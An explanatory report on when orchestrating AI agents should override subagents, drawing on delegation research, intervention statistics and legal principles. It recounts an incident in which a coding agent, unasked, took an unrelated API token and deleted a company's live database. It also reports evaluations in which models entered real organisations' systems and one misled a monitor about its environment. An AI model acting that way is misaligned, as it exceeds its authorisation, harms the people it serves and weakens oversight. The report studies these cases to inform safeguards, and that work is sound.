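# When an orchestrating AI should override the agents under it

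## Orchestrators, subordinate agents and the ways to override them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by repeatedly planning a step, carrying it out with software tools and observing the result. In many systems, several agents share one task. One of them, the orchestrator, divides the task, assigns the parts to the others and can change or end their work. The others are subordinate agents, which product documents often call "subagents". The orchestrator needs some rule for when to step in, how far to go, and when to leave the matter to a person. If it intervenes too little, it lets a subordinate agent do damage it could have prevented, and if it intervenes too much, it spoils work that was going well and loses much of the benefit of dividing the task.

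The arrangement is most common in programming. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government that draws on conversations with companies, found that few organisations deliberately connect agents across their business. It also found that commercial coding tools already start worker agents to handle parts of a task in parallel. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted in March that support for subagents had become widespread among coding agents.

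*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), defines delegation as a series of decisions that hands out work and also transfers authority and responsibility. Its example of a hierarchical relationship is an orchestrator and its sub-agent. On that view, a subordinate agent can make some decisions itself, at least temporarily, and an orchestrator that overrides it takes back authority it had delegated.

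### From a request to a combined result

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks a coding tool to make discount codes expire at midnight in the customer's time zone, and adds that nothing should go live until the weekend sale is over. The orchestrator has a coding agent edit the program, a testing agent run the shop's tests on the edited version, and a deployment agent install the result on the servers that customers use.

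Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes how such a handover works in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. The orchestrator writes a message summarising the subtask. The subordinate agent starts with a fresh context window (the text a model can take into account at one time), which contains that message, the agent's standing instructions and usually some notes on the project. The window does not include the earlier conversation with the user or the files the orchestrator has already read. The agent works with its own list of tools, which may be shorter than the orchestrator's, and returns only a summary. Much of the benefit is that the agent's search results and logs do not fill up the orchestrator's context. OpenAI's *Subagents* describes a similar process in Codex, the company's equivalent product, which starts the agents, passes on follow-up instructions, waits for all the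 results and merges them into one answer.

An orchestrator can exert some control over a subordinate agent before it acts, by choosing its tools. Tomašev and colleagues recommend that an agent pass on only the permissions a subtask requires, so that one compromised agent cannot endanger the whole system. The testing agent, for instance, doesn't need access to the live servers. But a limit in an agent's instructions doesn't block an action the way a limit in the software does. One of OpenAI's sample teams, for repairing a faulty settings window, includes an agent that reproduces the fault in a browser. Its instructions forbid it to edit the application's code, but its technical settings allow it to write files in the workspace. If it misreads its instructions and starts editing the code, only an intervention will stop it.

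### What each side can see

The coding agent has the local detail. It has read the function that checks discount codes and may have found that the gift-voucher page uses the same function, so a careless edit would make vouchers expire too. The orchestrator may see none of this unless the summary mentions it. But the orchestrator has the owner's request, the plan, the other agents' reports and the condition about the weekend sale. If it leaves that condition out of its message to the deployment agent, that agent may follow its instructions exactly and still put the new version live on Saturday at noon.

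In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) illustrate the same problem with an invented case. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes on an accurate request that leaves out the departure airport and the class of travel. A second agent fills the gaps with the usual assumptions and books a business-class seat from the wrong city. Reid and colleagues propose a form with fixed fields, where an empty field halts the booking and prompts a question. They cite a count that attributes roughly a third of failures in multi-agent systems to miscoordination between agents. They also point out that a group of agents may not be safe even if each agent is safe and reliable alone.

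An orchestrator is often no more capable than the agents under it. In both Claude Code and Codex, a subordinate agent runs on the same model as its orchestrator unless someone configures it otherwise. Reid and colleagues list a shared model as a risk factor, because agents built on it tend to share blind spots and are worse at catching each other's errors. Any advantage the orchestrator has therefore comes mainly from what it can see. It is well placed to overrule the deployment agent about the weekend, but not the coding agent about how the expiry function should work.

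Authority can make this worse. Tomašev and colleagues borrow a term from aviation, the authority gradient, for a gap in rank or experience so large that it impedes communication and causes errors. They suggest that a subordinate agent may be reluctant to challenge a request because training has inclined models to follow instructions and to agree. If an orchestrator gives the coding agent a mistaken correction, the agent might comply instead of raising the problem with gift vouchers.

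### Eight ways to intervene

An override is any act by which the overseer replaces or blocks a subordinate agent's decision. The first three interventions below are not overrides, because the agent still makes the decision.

1. **Observe.** The orchestrator follows the work and changes nothing. It can check only the finished result or track the steps along the way. Tomašev and colleagues consider the second, which costs more, essential for long or critical tasks.
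2. **Ask.** The orchestrator asks the coding agent why it has touched the gift-voucher page. The answer may settle the matter, at the price of a short delay.
3. **Warn.** The orchestrator tells the deployment agent that a sale is running until Sunday night, and leaves the agent to draw the conclusion.
4. **Deny one action.** The orchestrator, a person or an automatic rule blocks the command that would install the new version, and the agent carries on with the rest. In Claude Code a user can refuse a single tool call without stopping the subagent that made it.
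5. **Undo a step.** The orchestrator restores the code to its state before an edit. This is cheap when the agent works on a separate copy of the code, an option that Claude Code offers. It is impossible for an email that has already reached customers.
6. **Change the agent's instructions or tools.** The orchestrator tells the coding agent to leave the voucher page alone, or removes its ability to write files. Claude Code permits the first by message in the middle of a task. It rules out the second: no message from another agent can alter a subagent's permission settings.
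7. **Take over.** The orchestrator finishes the edit itself or gives it to a different agent, which may have to rediscover what the first one had learned.
8. **Terminate.** The orchestrator stops the agent. Even this may be provisional. A Claude Code subagent that the orchestrator has stopped resumes, with its full history, when a new message reaches it; one that the user has stopped stays stopped until the user revives it.

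The order reflects how much of the agent's decision-making each step displaces, which is only a rough guide to how much harm it can do. Terminating the testing agent mid-run wastes a few minutes, but terminating the deployment agent halfway through an installation could leave some servers on the new version and some on the old, which is worse than having them all on either version.

Tomašev and colleagues propose choosing the response to a failed subtask according to whether its effects are reversible. The responses range from adjusting an agent's operating parameters, through giving the subtask to another agent, to redoing the whole division of labour. A failure in a reversible subtask can trigger automatic reassignment, while a failure in an irreversible and critical one must lead to immediate termination or escalation to a human. They also warn that a system that reacts too readily may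 pass a task back and forth between barely qualified agents or let a single failure set off a cascade of reassignments, and they propose cooling-off periods to limit this. This is a design proposal, not a measured result. Reversibility is a sensible guide to how much is at stake, but it doesn't help establish whether the orchestrator is right that something has gone wrong.

### Passing the decision to a person

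Escalation means passing a decision up, from a subordinate agent to the orchestrator or from the orchestrator to a person. It changes who decides and leaves open what they will do, so it is not a ninth and strongest step on the list above. An orchestrator can ask the shop's owner while holding back the installation or while letting the work continue. Some decisions need escalation however capable the agents are. If the tests show that the new rule will cancel a batch of codes that customers have already received, the code does not determine whether to annoy those customers or postpone the change, so somebody has to choose.

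Both products reserve certain decisions for people. When a Claude Code subagent reaches an action that needs permission, the request appears in the user's session with the name of the agent that made it. Anthropic specifies that no message from any agent counts as the user's approval, so the orchestrator cannot consent on the user's behalf. Codex also shows the user which agent is asking. If it cannot present the request to anyone, the action fails and the orchestrator receives an error.

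Limited attention restricts how well people can oversee agents. Reid and colleagues count it as a risk factor when agents act faster, and in greater numbers, than human reviewers can meaningfully scrutinise. Tomašev and colleagues use the management term "span of control" to argue that designers need to establish how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors.

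### Intervening too much and too little

Over-intervention is overriding an agent when leaving it alone would have given a better result, and under-intervention is leaving it alone when an available override would have done so. Both are hard to measure directly because they depend on what would have happened otherwise. It is easier to count how often a check is wrong. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions (or sound runs) that the check flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of harmful actions (or failing runs) that it misses.

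Take a check that examines 1,000 actions, 50 of them harmful. The figures are invented.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless actions | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The false-positive rate is 10% (95 of 950), and the false-negative rate is 20% (10 of 50). Yet about 70% of the flags (95 of 135) are false alarms, because harmless actions are much more common than harmful ones.

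The value of such a check depends on how much damage a harmful action does. Suppose the orchestrator blocks everything the check flags, each wrongly blocked action wastes five minutes, and blocking a harmful action wastes no time. Let *d* be the damage, in minutes, that one harmful action does. Without the check, the loss is 50*d*. With it, the loss is 95 × 5 = 475 minutes from false alarms plus 10*d* from the harmful actions it misses. The check is worthwhile only if 475 + 10*d* is less than 50*d*, which means *d* must exceed about 12 minutes. With the same error rates, the check would do net harm if it guarded a testing agent whose worst mistake wastes five minutes, but it would be well worth having for a deployment agent that could take the shop offline for an afternoon.

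A filter that matches words can block harmless commands and allow harmful ones. In one of Anthropic's examples, a subagent may read a database but not change it, and a script rejects any command containing a word such as UPDATE, DELETE or DROP. The script would also reject a harmless search for log entries with the word "update" in them, and it would allow a command that runs a separate file in which the deletion is written.

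The two pairs of terms do not correspond exactly. A check can be right that a run is heading for failure, and the override can still be over-intervention, because the agent would have noticed its mistake a step later or because the correction made matters worse. A false alarm that leads only to a question does little harm. If a check misses a failing run that no available override could have saved, that is a false negative but not under-intervention. A low error rate is useful evidence about a check, but it does not show whether acting on the check improves the result.

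### Subsidiarity and proportionality

Political thought and law have dealt for longer with the question of when a higher level should displace a lower one. Subsidiarity, the principle that a higher level acts only where the lower level cannot do enough and the higher level can do better, comes from Catholic social teaching. Its best-known statement is in Pius XI's encyclical (papal letter) *Quadragesimo Anno* (1931). Pius called it an injustice to assign to a larger association what smaller and subordinate ones can do. He also argued that the state was overwhelmed because it had taken over the work of such groups, and that leaving lesser matters to them would make it freer to do the tasks that only it can do, "directing, watching, urging, restraining".

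The principle of subsidiarity entered the European Union's founding law with the treaty signed in 1992. The European Parliament's *The principle of subsidiarity* explains that, outside its areas of exclusive power, the Union may act only when member states cannot sufficiently achieve an objective and the Union can achieve it better because of the action's scale or effects. Article 5 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* (2020) pairs subsidiarity with proportionality, which requires that a measure serve its aim, go no further than needed and do no more harm than good. Subsidiarity bears on whether the orchestrator should step in at all, and proportionality on how far down the list of eight it should go.

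None of these texts concerns software, so this report applies them to agents by analogy. That analogy needs testing against what happens when orchestrators do and do not intervene. Pius's moral argument does not apply to agents, because it rests on what society owes to people and their associations, and a testing agent has no comparable claim to its share of the work. His practical argument applies more easily, since an orchestrator also has limited attention and loses local detail when it takes over a subordinate's job. The exception for exclusive powers also has a counterpart, because the coding agent never had the authority to decide how to divide the task or in what order the parts should run.

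## The PocketOS database deletion: an agent that was not stopped

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's live database while working on another task. The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It had no orchestrator above it, so the only checks were the people at PocketOS and whatever limits Cursor and the company hosting the data had built into their software. None of them blocked the deletion.

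The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which the founder, Jer Crane, posted the next day. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the software where developers can try changes safely. It ran into a credential mismatch, an error over login details, and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, though nobody had asked for a deletion. The volume was a unit of storage at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's data.

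To carry it out, the agent needed an API token, a digital key that lets one program give commands to another. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, and he writes that he did not know it could also delete volumes. The agent used the token to send Railway a single command to delete the volume, identified by its ID number. Railway's system ran the command without requiring confirmation. The volume held production data, the live records that customers depended on, and the deletion also erased its backups. Crane writes that this took nine seconds. The newest copy he could find was three months old.

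On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment system was still billing them. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

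### Recovery and repairs

Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, recovered the data within half an hour of making contact with Crane on Sunday, according to *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Railway had kept separate disaster backups at another site. Crane writes that he had alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion. If Leib's and Crane's accounts are both right, most of the outage was spent waiting for the problem to reach someone who knew about those backups and could use them.

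Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it, but the older command that the agent used took effect immediately. Railway has now given that command the same 48-hour delay and has also delayed the deletion of backups.

Crane complains that every Railway token gives full access. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed, though he concedes that the process for creating tokens steered users towards the broadest kind. Both may be partly right. The narrower tokens he lists restrict access to one workspace, project or environment, but apparently not to one kind of operation. Crane could have had a token that worked only in staging, but probably not one limited to managing domains.

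Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. In June, Cursor added an automatic review of riskier actions to its command-line tool, which may or may not have been a response to the PocketOS incident (Cursor, 2026). Crane's post describes repairs at PocketOS and lists demands on vendors, mainly for a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself. Crane had contacted lawyers by then, and Railway had a product to defend, so their claims about who was to blame are weaker evidence than the sequence of events, on which they largely agree.

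The agent's explanation is even weaker evidence. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. News reports called this a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that such a system generates text from patterns in its training data and the conversation, and that agents can be sycophantic. The guess is a plausible cause, but a reply written afterwards is not a record of what led to the command. One of the rules the agent said it had broken forbade destructive *git* commands, which act on a project's version history. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, although whoever wrote the rule would surely have wanted it to apply.

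### Where an overseer could have stepped in

The table shows what an orchestrator would have seen at each stage if it had been following the agent's actions as they happened, and the mildest response that would probably have been enough. These are judgments about a hypothetical case.

| Stage | What the overseer would have seen | Mildest sufficient response |
|---|---|---|
| Before the task | A powerful token in a file the agent could read | Move the token or replace it with a narrower one |
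| Credential mismatch | An ordinary error in a test environment | Observe |
| Choice of a fix | A plan to delete storage, which nobody had requested | Ask what else uses the volume, and check the answer before any deletion |
| Search for a token | The agent reading unrelated files and taking a key meant for web domains | Deny use of the key and let the task continue |
| Delete command | An instruction to delete a volume, identified only by a number | Hold the command and escalate to Crane |
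| After the deletion | Missing data | Restore a copy, if one exists |

The best time to intervene was when the agent searched for a token. An orchestrator would have needed to know only what it had delegated, not how Railway arranges its storage, and a repair in staging did not include borrowing a token from elsewhere to delete things. Refusing the token would have done little harm, since the agent could have reported that it was unable to fix the login, and Crane could have supplied the right details. A persistent agent might have looked for another token, and the orchestrator would then have had to tell it to leave storage alone. Stopping the agent altogether would also have saved the database, but it would have ended the rest of the agent's work.

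Only asking the agent a question would have been riskier. Judging by its later explanation, the agent would have answered that the volume belonged to staging, and an orchestrator running on the same model might well have accepted that answer. Asking helps only if the deletion is on hold while someone checks the answer against Railway's records.

When the agent sent the command, the orchestrator could not tell from an identification number whether the volume held test data or a company's bookings. Railway was better placed to find out, and Crane wanted Railway's system to ask for confirmation and name the service using the volume. An orchestrator that receives only a summary when the work is finished, as in the products described earlier, would have learned of the deletion too late to stop it. A person watching the screen would also have learned too late, unless the software held the command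 until they answered.

### Warning signs before and after the fact

Some of the danger was on record before 24 April. Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deleted its backups. Eleven days earlier, another customer had lost a volume through the same command and asked for help on Railway's forum, in a thread called *Postgress volume lost* (2026). An employee answered that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made on the website. A Cursor user running a version from February had also reported, in *Agent executes destructive git commands without confirmation*, that the tool ran such commands without the approval prompt that the user's settings should have produced.

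These reports seem more significant now than they would have before the deletion. A popular tool attracts many complaints, and presumably most are not followed by a serious incident. A careful customer could have learned from these reports that deletion through the API was final and that Cursor's prompts might fail, but not that an agent repairing a login would try to delete storage.

Other facts became clear only afterwards. Crane did not know how much his token allowed, and Abdelwahab accepts that Railway had not made it obvious. Nothing in the command showed that the volume held live data. Crane also did not know that disaster backups existed. Unlike the other facts, this one makes the deletion look less dangerous in hindsight than it could have looked to anyone deciding on Friday. A fair test of an overseer leaves out all these facts. The overseer could still have seen that nobody had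 requested the deletion and that the key came from an unrelated file, which was enough to justify holding the command.

O'Reilly's *When an Agent Deletes the Production Database* argues that AI amplifies existing problems and was not the cause here. The argument is persuasive about the size of the loss, because a person's faulty script with the same token could have done as much damage. But a weak token system doesn't explain why the agent chose to fix a login problem by deleting data.

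### Models that took real systems for a simulation

If the agent's explanation is right, the agent was wrong about where its action would take effect. Anthropic has documented a related error in cybersecurity tests in which Claude models had to break into a fictional target. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup had left the models connected, and they entered the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) treated this mainly as an operational failure that had given the models a false belief. Anthropic's September assessment, which covers four incidents and seven runs, withdrew much of that reading. In the case that worried the company most, Claude Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as simulated. When researchers showed separate copies of the model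 each piece of evidence in isolation, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly acknowledged such evidence in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the reasoning was biased towards carrying on. Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake when it recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

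Judging by the 79% figure, an orchestrator checking a subordinate agent's belief may do better to examine the evidence afresh than to read the agent's account of it. Mythos 5's account would have misled one of Anthropic's own automatic monitors, which accepted that the environment was simulated and missed the incident. Researchers also replayed the run with a reminder of which systems were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. A standing rule against destructive commands, like the one at PocketOS, may lose its effect in a similar way, though nobody has tested that on the PocketOS session. The cases also differ in that the test models were told to attack something and ran without the usual safeguards, whereas the PocketOS agent had an ordinary repair to do and really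 was working in a test environment. Finally, Anthropic was assessing its own models, though it has engaged METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to investigate too.

### Why irreversibility favours acting early

If an agent makes a mistake that can be undone, an orchestrator can let it proceed, look at the result and correct it. But the orchestrator has to decide whether to stop a permanent deletion before it can see the result, so it has weaker evidence to go on.

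An orchestrator can hold a deletion on much weaker evidence when the lost data would be hard to recover. Let *p* be the probability that the deletion is a mistake, *L* the loss if a mistaken deletion goes through, and *c* the loss from holding the command while someone checks it. If the check always catches the mistake, holding is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *c*/*L*. Suppose a check takes 5 minutes and rebuilding the lost records takes 2,000 hours, or 120,000 minutes (both figures are invented). Then the orchestrator should hold the command if there is more than a 1 in 24,000 chance that it is wrong. If the host keeps deleted data for 48 hours and restoring it takes an hour, the threshold rises to 1 in 12. A check that catches only half of the mistakes doubles both thresholds.

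Repetition makes a rare error more dangerous. If one deletion in 10,000 is a serious mistake and an agent makes 5,000 deletions, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.9999^5,000, or about 39%, assuming the errors are independent. Each correct deletion saves a little time, but a single mistake can destroy a company's only copy of its records.

This is a reason to hold particular actions, but only a weak reason to supervise the whole task more closely. If an agent had to ask before every deletion, including those of its own temporary files, people would soon approve the requests without looking. Cursor makes the same point about its approval prompts. How far the damage would spread matters as well as whether it can be undone. On the 0-to-10 harm scale in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production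 database scores 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company scores 10.

Whether an action can be reversed also depends on the system it affects. With Railway's 48-hour delay, the command the agent sent in April would now do far less damage. Even the original deletion proved reversible, but PocketOS could not have counted on that, and restoring the data could not undo the disruption to its customers that Saturday.

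The PocketOS case doesn't give a value for *p*, because it is a single harmful deletion and we don't know how often an agent with a similar key met a similar obstacle and asked for help, or made a sensible deletion. Publicity adds a further bias, since harmful deletions can make the news and an agent stopping to ask its user a question doesn't. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the case as incident 1469, and Crane's post had drawn more than 6.8 million views within days.

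Anthropic's July review found six runs with unauthorised access among 141,006, or about 4 in 100,000. But those runs were all cybersecurity tests, and the search missed a group of transcripts in which the company later found the fourth incident. Rates also vary between models. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against roughly 30% for two newer ones. Figures from such tests are no substitute for the rate at which coding agents delete live databases. Deleting a company's records is so harmful that the mere possibility of the error justifies a five-minute check. That possibility alone would not justify stopping every agent that meets a login error, because whether to stop them all depends on how many would have fixed the problem harmlessly.

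## When an accurate critic makes agents worse

Researchers can measure how much sound work an overseer spoils by running the same benchmark tasks with and without it, which isn't possible with a single incident such as the PocketOS deletion. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Writer, tested an overseer that was good at predicting failure but lowered one agent's success rate by about 26 percentage points.

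### One critic, three agents

The overseer was a critic, a small language model (Qwen3-0.6B) that estimates how likely an agent is to fail. Vasudev and colleagues trained it on 7,636 steps from earlier runs, labelling each step only by whether its run eventually succeeded. The critic received neither the wider plan nor reports from other agents, so it lacked the extra information that can give an orchestrator an advantage.

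On tasks it had not seen before, the critic had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.94. This means there is a 94% probability that the critic gives a randomly chosen sample from the failing runs a higher risk score than one from the successful runs. Guessing yields an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking yields 1. AUROC does not depend on the alarm threshold, so a critic with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms.

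When the critic put the probability of failure above 60%, it triggered one of two interventions. *Rollback* overrode the agent by undoing its last action, restoring the environment and letting it try again. *Append* let the action stand and left the decision with the agent, but added a short warning that the critic predicted failure and that the agent should reconsider. Vasudev and colleagues tested each intervention with the critic's raw probabilities and with calibrated ones, which they had rescaled to match observed failure rates more closely. An agent could take up to 15 actions per task, and the critic could intervene up to three times.

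The agents ran on the models Qwen-3-8B, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1. They attempted 100 questions from HotPotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents; 30 tasks from GAIA, which involves web research and other tools; and 202 simulated household chores from ALFWorld. The critic's training included nothing from ALFWorld. The table gives average success rates over two or three runs.

| Benchmark | Agent | Alone | With the critic (worst to best version) | Best change, in points |
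|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% | −2.3 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% | 0.0 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% | −25.5 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% | −4.4 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% | −3.3 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% | −30.0 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% | +2.8 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% | +1.1 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% | +0.5 |

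MiniMax-M2.1's losses are far too large to be chance. The 2.8-point gain for Qwen-3-8B is much less certain. Vasudev and colleagues report a p-value of 0.014 for it, but they also estimate that their ALFWorld experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 4 points or more. If they didn't correct the p-value for having tried four versions, doing so would make the result narrowly miss the usual 5% standard.

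Warning an agent can do as much damage as overriding it with a rollback, even though a warning leaves the agent in charge. On HotPotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 scored about 38% with rollbacks and 35 to 37% with warnings. The number of interventions doesn't explain the differences between agents. With raw probabilities, the critic intervened on average 2.5 times per task with GLM-4.7 and 2.8 times with MiniMax-M2.1, yet rollbacks didn't lower GLM-4.7's score on HotPotQA.

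### The break-even failure rate

Vasudev and colleagues explain these results with three rates:

- *p*, the failure rate, is the share of runs that fail when the agent works alone.
- *r*, the recovery rate, is the share of those failing runs that succeed with the intervention.
- *d*, the disruption rate, is the share of runs that would have succeeded alone but fail with the intervention.

In *N* runs, *Np* would fail alone, and the intervention rescues *Npr* of them. The other *N*(1 − *p*) would succeed, and it spoils *N*(1 − *p*)*d*. Subtracting the spoiled runs from the rescued ones and dividing by *N* gives the change in the success rate:

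change = *p*·*r* − (1 − *p*)·*d*

Intervening helps if *p*·*r* is greater than (1 − *p*)·*d*. Moving the terms with *p* to one side gives *p*(*r* + *d*) > *d*, or

*p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*)

Before the full ALFWorld experiment, Vasudev and colleagues ran a pilot on 50 tasks with Qwen-3-8B. They found *p* = 0.89, *r* = 0.12 and *d* = 0.56. The failure rate, *p*, is above the threshold of 0.56/0.68, or about 0.82. The formula gives a gain of 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points.

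In this pilot the disruption rate was nearly five times the recovery rate, but intervening still helped because there were few successful runs to disrupt. At these rates, 1,000 runs would include 890 failures, of which the critic would rescue about 107, and 110 successes, of which it would spoil about 62. Vasudev and colleagues confuse counts with rates when they describe a surplus of recovered over disrupted runs as *d*/*r* < 1. Some of their other figures are also inconsistent. They give MiniMax-M2.1 a ratio of 7.3 disruptions to each recovery, but their table of counts lists 62 disruptions and 61 recoveries. The success rates, which they publish run by run, are more reliable evidence.

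The opposite happened on one set of 100 HotPotQA questions. Qwen-3-8B failed 42 of them without intervention. The intervention corrected 7 of those failures but caused 11 new ones among the other 58 questions, so *r* was 17% and *d* was 19%. The threshold was therefore 53%, well above the 42% failure rate, and accuracy fell by 4 percentage points.

A high failure rate isn't enough to justify intervening, because the rate at which intervening helps depends on the agent and the task. Qwen-3-8B failed 81% of GAIA tasks, and the critic still seemed to make it worse. In another test, the model had to write a software patch in one go. It failed 90% of the time, and neither intervention helped. A second attempt gave it no new information.

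### How the critic spoiled correct answers

When asked for a Cantonese slang term that can mean "ghost man" and refers to Westerners, Qwen-3-8B correctly answered "Gweilo" at once. The critic then intervened three times, and the agent ended up giving Chinese characters instead of the English term. In another run, the agent immediately identified which star of *Roseanne* was in *Scream 2*. An intervention sent it to search, the search triggered further interventions, and it ran out of steps without answering. With MiniMax-M2.1, the share of HotPotQA questions left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. A higher limit on actions might have saved some of those runs.

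According to Vasudev and colleagues, all the disruptions on HotPotQA occurred in the first two steps of runs that the agent would have completed successfully alone. They recommend forbidding interventions that early. Waiting helped Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, where it scored 53% when the critic could intervene only after step 5, compared with 51% when it could intervene at any time and 57% without the critic. But on ALFWorld, late warnings left the agent at its original 5.8%, and late rollbacks lowered it to 4.3%. The best time to intervene depends on the task, and delay does less harm on these benchmarks than it would before an irreversible deletion.

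The critic's interventions were also only slightly better timed than random ones. Qwen-3-8B scored 51% on HotPotQA with the critic and 49% with random interventions at the same frequency. The agent scored 57% unaided, and with the critic it stayed below that at every alarm threshold from 0.4 to 0.9.

One reason the critic did so little better than chance, despite its high AUROC, is that it raised too many alarms. In the set of 100 questions above, it used all three interventions on 78, although the agent alone would have failed only 42. So at least 36 questions that the agent would have got right received all three interventions.

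Another possible reason is that the critic had learned to recognise hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. It solved the first nine times and the second once. A predictor that gives every run of the first task a risk of 0.1 and every run of the second a risk of 0.9 has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs, even though it uses no information about individual runs. Within either task its AUROC is 0.50, so it can't identify the runs that need help. The early-warning monitors tested in the paper scored only 0.50 to 0.55 when comparing runs of the same task, whereas stopping runs early became worthwhile at about 0.84 to 0.93.

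Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did not test the Writer critic, but its AUROC comes from only 21 tasks, so differences in difficulty could account for much of it. An orchestrator needs to distinguish a hard task from an unlucky run because a restart may rescue the unlucky run, while a task that is too hard for the agent may need a different model. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) argues that a forecast of failure helps in choosing a response only when it identifies what is going wrong in that particular run.

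### The ceiling on perfect prediction

Vasudev and colleagues also calculated what rollback would achieve on HotPotQA if the critic intervened only in runs that were going to fail. With perfect prediction, *d* is zero and the gain is *p*·*r*, which came to 7.7 points for Qwen-3-8B, 4.7 for GLM-4.7 and 4.0 for MiniMax-M2.1. Qwen-3-8B fails 43% of these questions, so rollback would rescue only about 18% of its failures. Since the calculation already assumes perfect prediction, raising that share would require a better correction.

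The alternative is to let the agent finish two separate attempts and keep the better one. If the choice were always right, this would add 11.0 points for Qwen-3-8B, 6.7 for GLM-4.7 and 11.0 for MiniMax-M2.1. Nothing interrupts a run that is going well, and whoever chooses can examine complete results. The gain depends on how much luck is involved. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving a task, at least one of two independent attempts will succeed 75% of the time, but if it can never solve the task, a second attempt adds nothing.

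Choosing between attempts can also go wrong. When Vasudev and colleagues used the critic's scores to pick between a successful and a failed attempt, the choice was correct in 7 of 11 cases for GLM-4.7 and in 2 of 8 for Qwen-3-8B. Choosing also requires a second run and keeping both attempts from affecting anything outside. For example, an orchestrator can compare two drafts of the shop's discount code, but it can't send customers two different emails and then take one back.

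For Qwen-3-8B, simply trying again would rescue more failures than rollback did, so some of the recoveries and disruptions in the experiment were probably luck. Separating luck from the effect of intervening requires running the agent from the same state both with and without the intervention, as Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) do in *Calibration Is Not Control*.

### What a 50-task pilot can establish

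Vasudev and colleagues recommend running 50 to 100 tasks with and without the intervention before deploying it. The operator estimates *p*, *r* and *d* from the results and goes ahead only if *p* exceeds the threshold by a safety margin.

The formula has to match the pilot it came from, because it only rearranges the pilot's counts. In the ALFWorld pilot, rollback raised the success rate by 4.7 points, which differs from the calculated 4.5 only because of rounding. The full run of 202 tasks is a better test because it shows whether the pilot predicted later results. In that run, the agent alone had a success rate of 5.8%, compared with 10.7% in the pilot, and rollback added 2.1 points with raw probabilities and 1.1 with calibrated ones. The warning produced the largest gain, 2.8 points. The pilot correctly predicted that rollback would help but overestimated the gain by a factor of two or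 more.

The pilot's counts are small. Its percentages are consistent with 150 runs (50 tasks, three times each), with 16 recoveries and 9 disruptions. If the intervention had no real effect and each changed outcome was equally likely to be a recovery or a disruption, a split at least this favourable would still occur about 11% of the time. If those counts are right, the 56% disruption rate is based on 16 successful runs.

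But a loss of 26 points would be hard to miss even with 50 tasks. The pilot is much better at ruling out a harmful intervention than at confirming a slightly helpful one, and Vasudev and colleagues also consider this its main value. An operator would need a new pilot for each agent and type of work. The researchers did not test whether rates from question answering carry over to programming, and they doubt that they do.

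### Better corrections

Later studies have changed the critic, the agent or the correction rather than repeating the experiment. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested SWE-PRM, a method in which a critic comments on a programming agent's work as it proceeds, and found that its effect depended similarly on the agent. It added 4.2 points for an agent that solved 48% of tasks alone, but took away 3.2 points from one that solved 67%.

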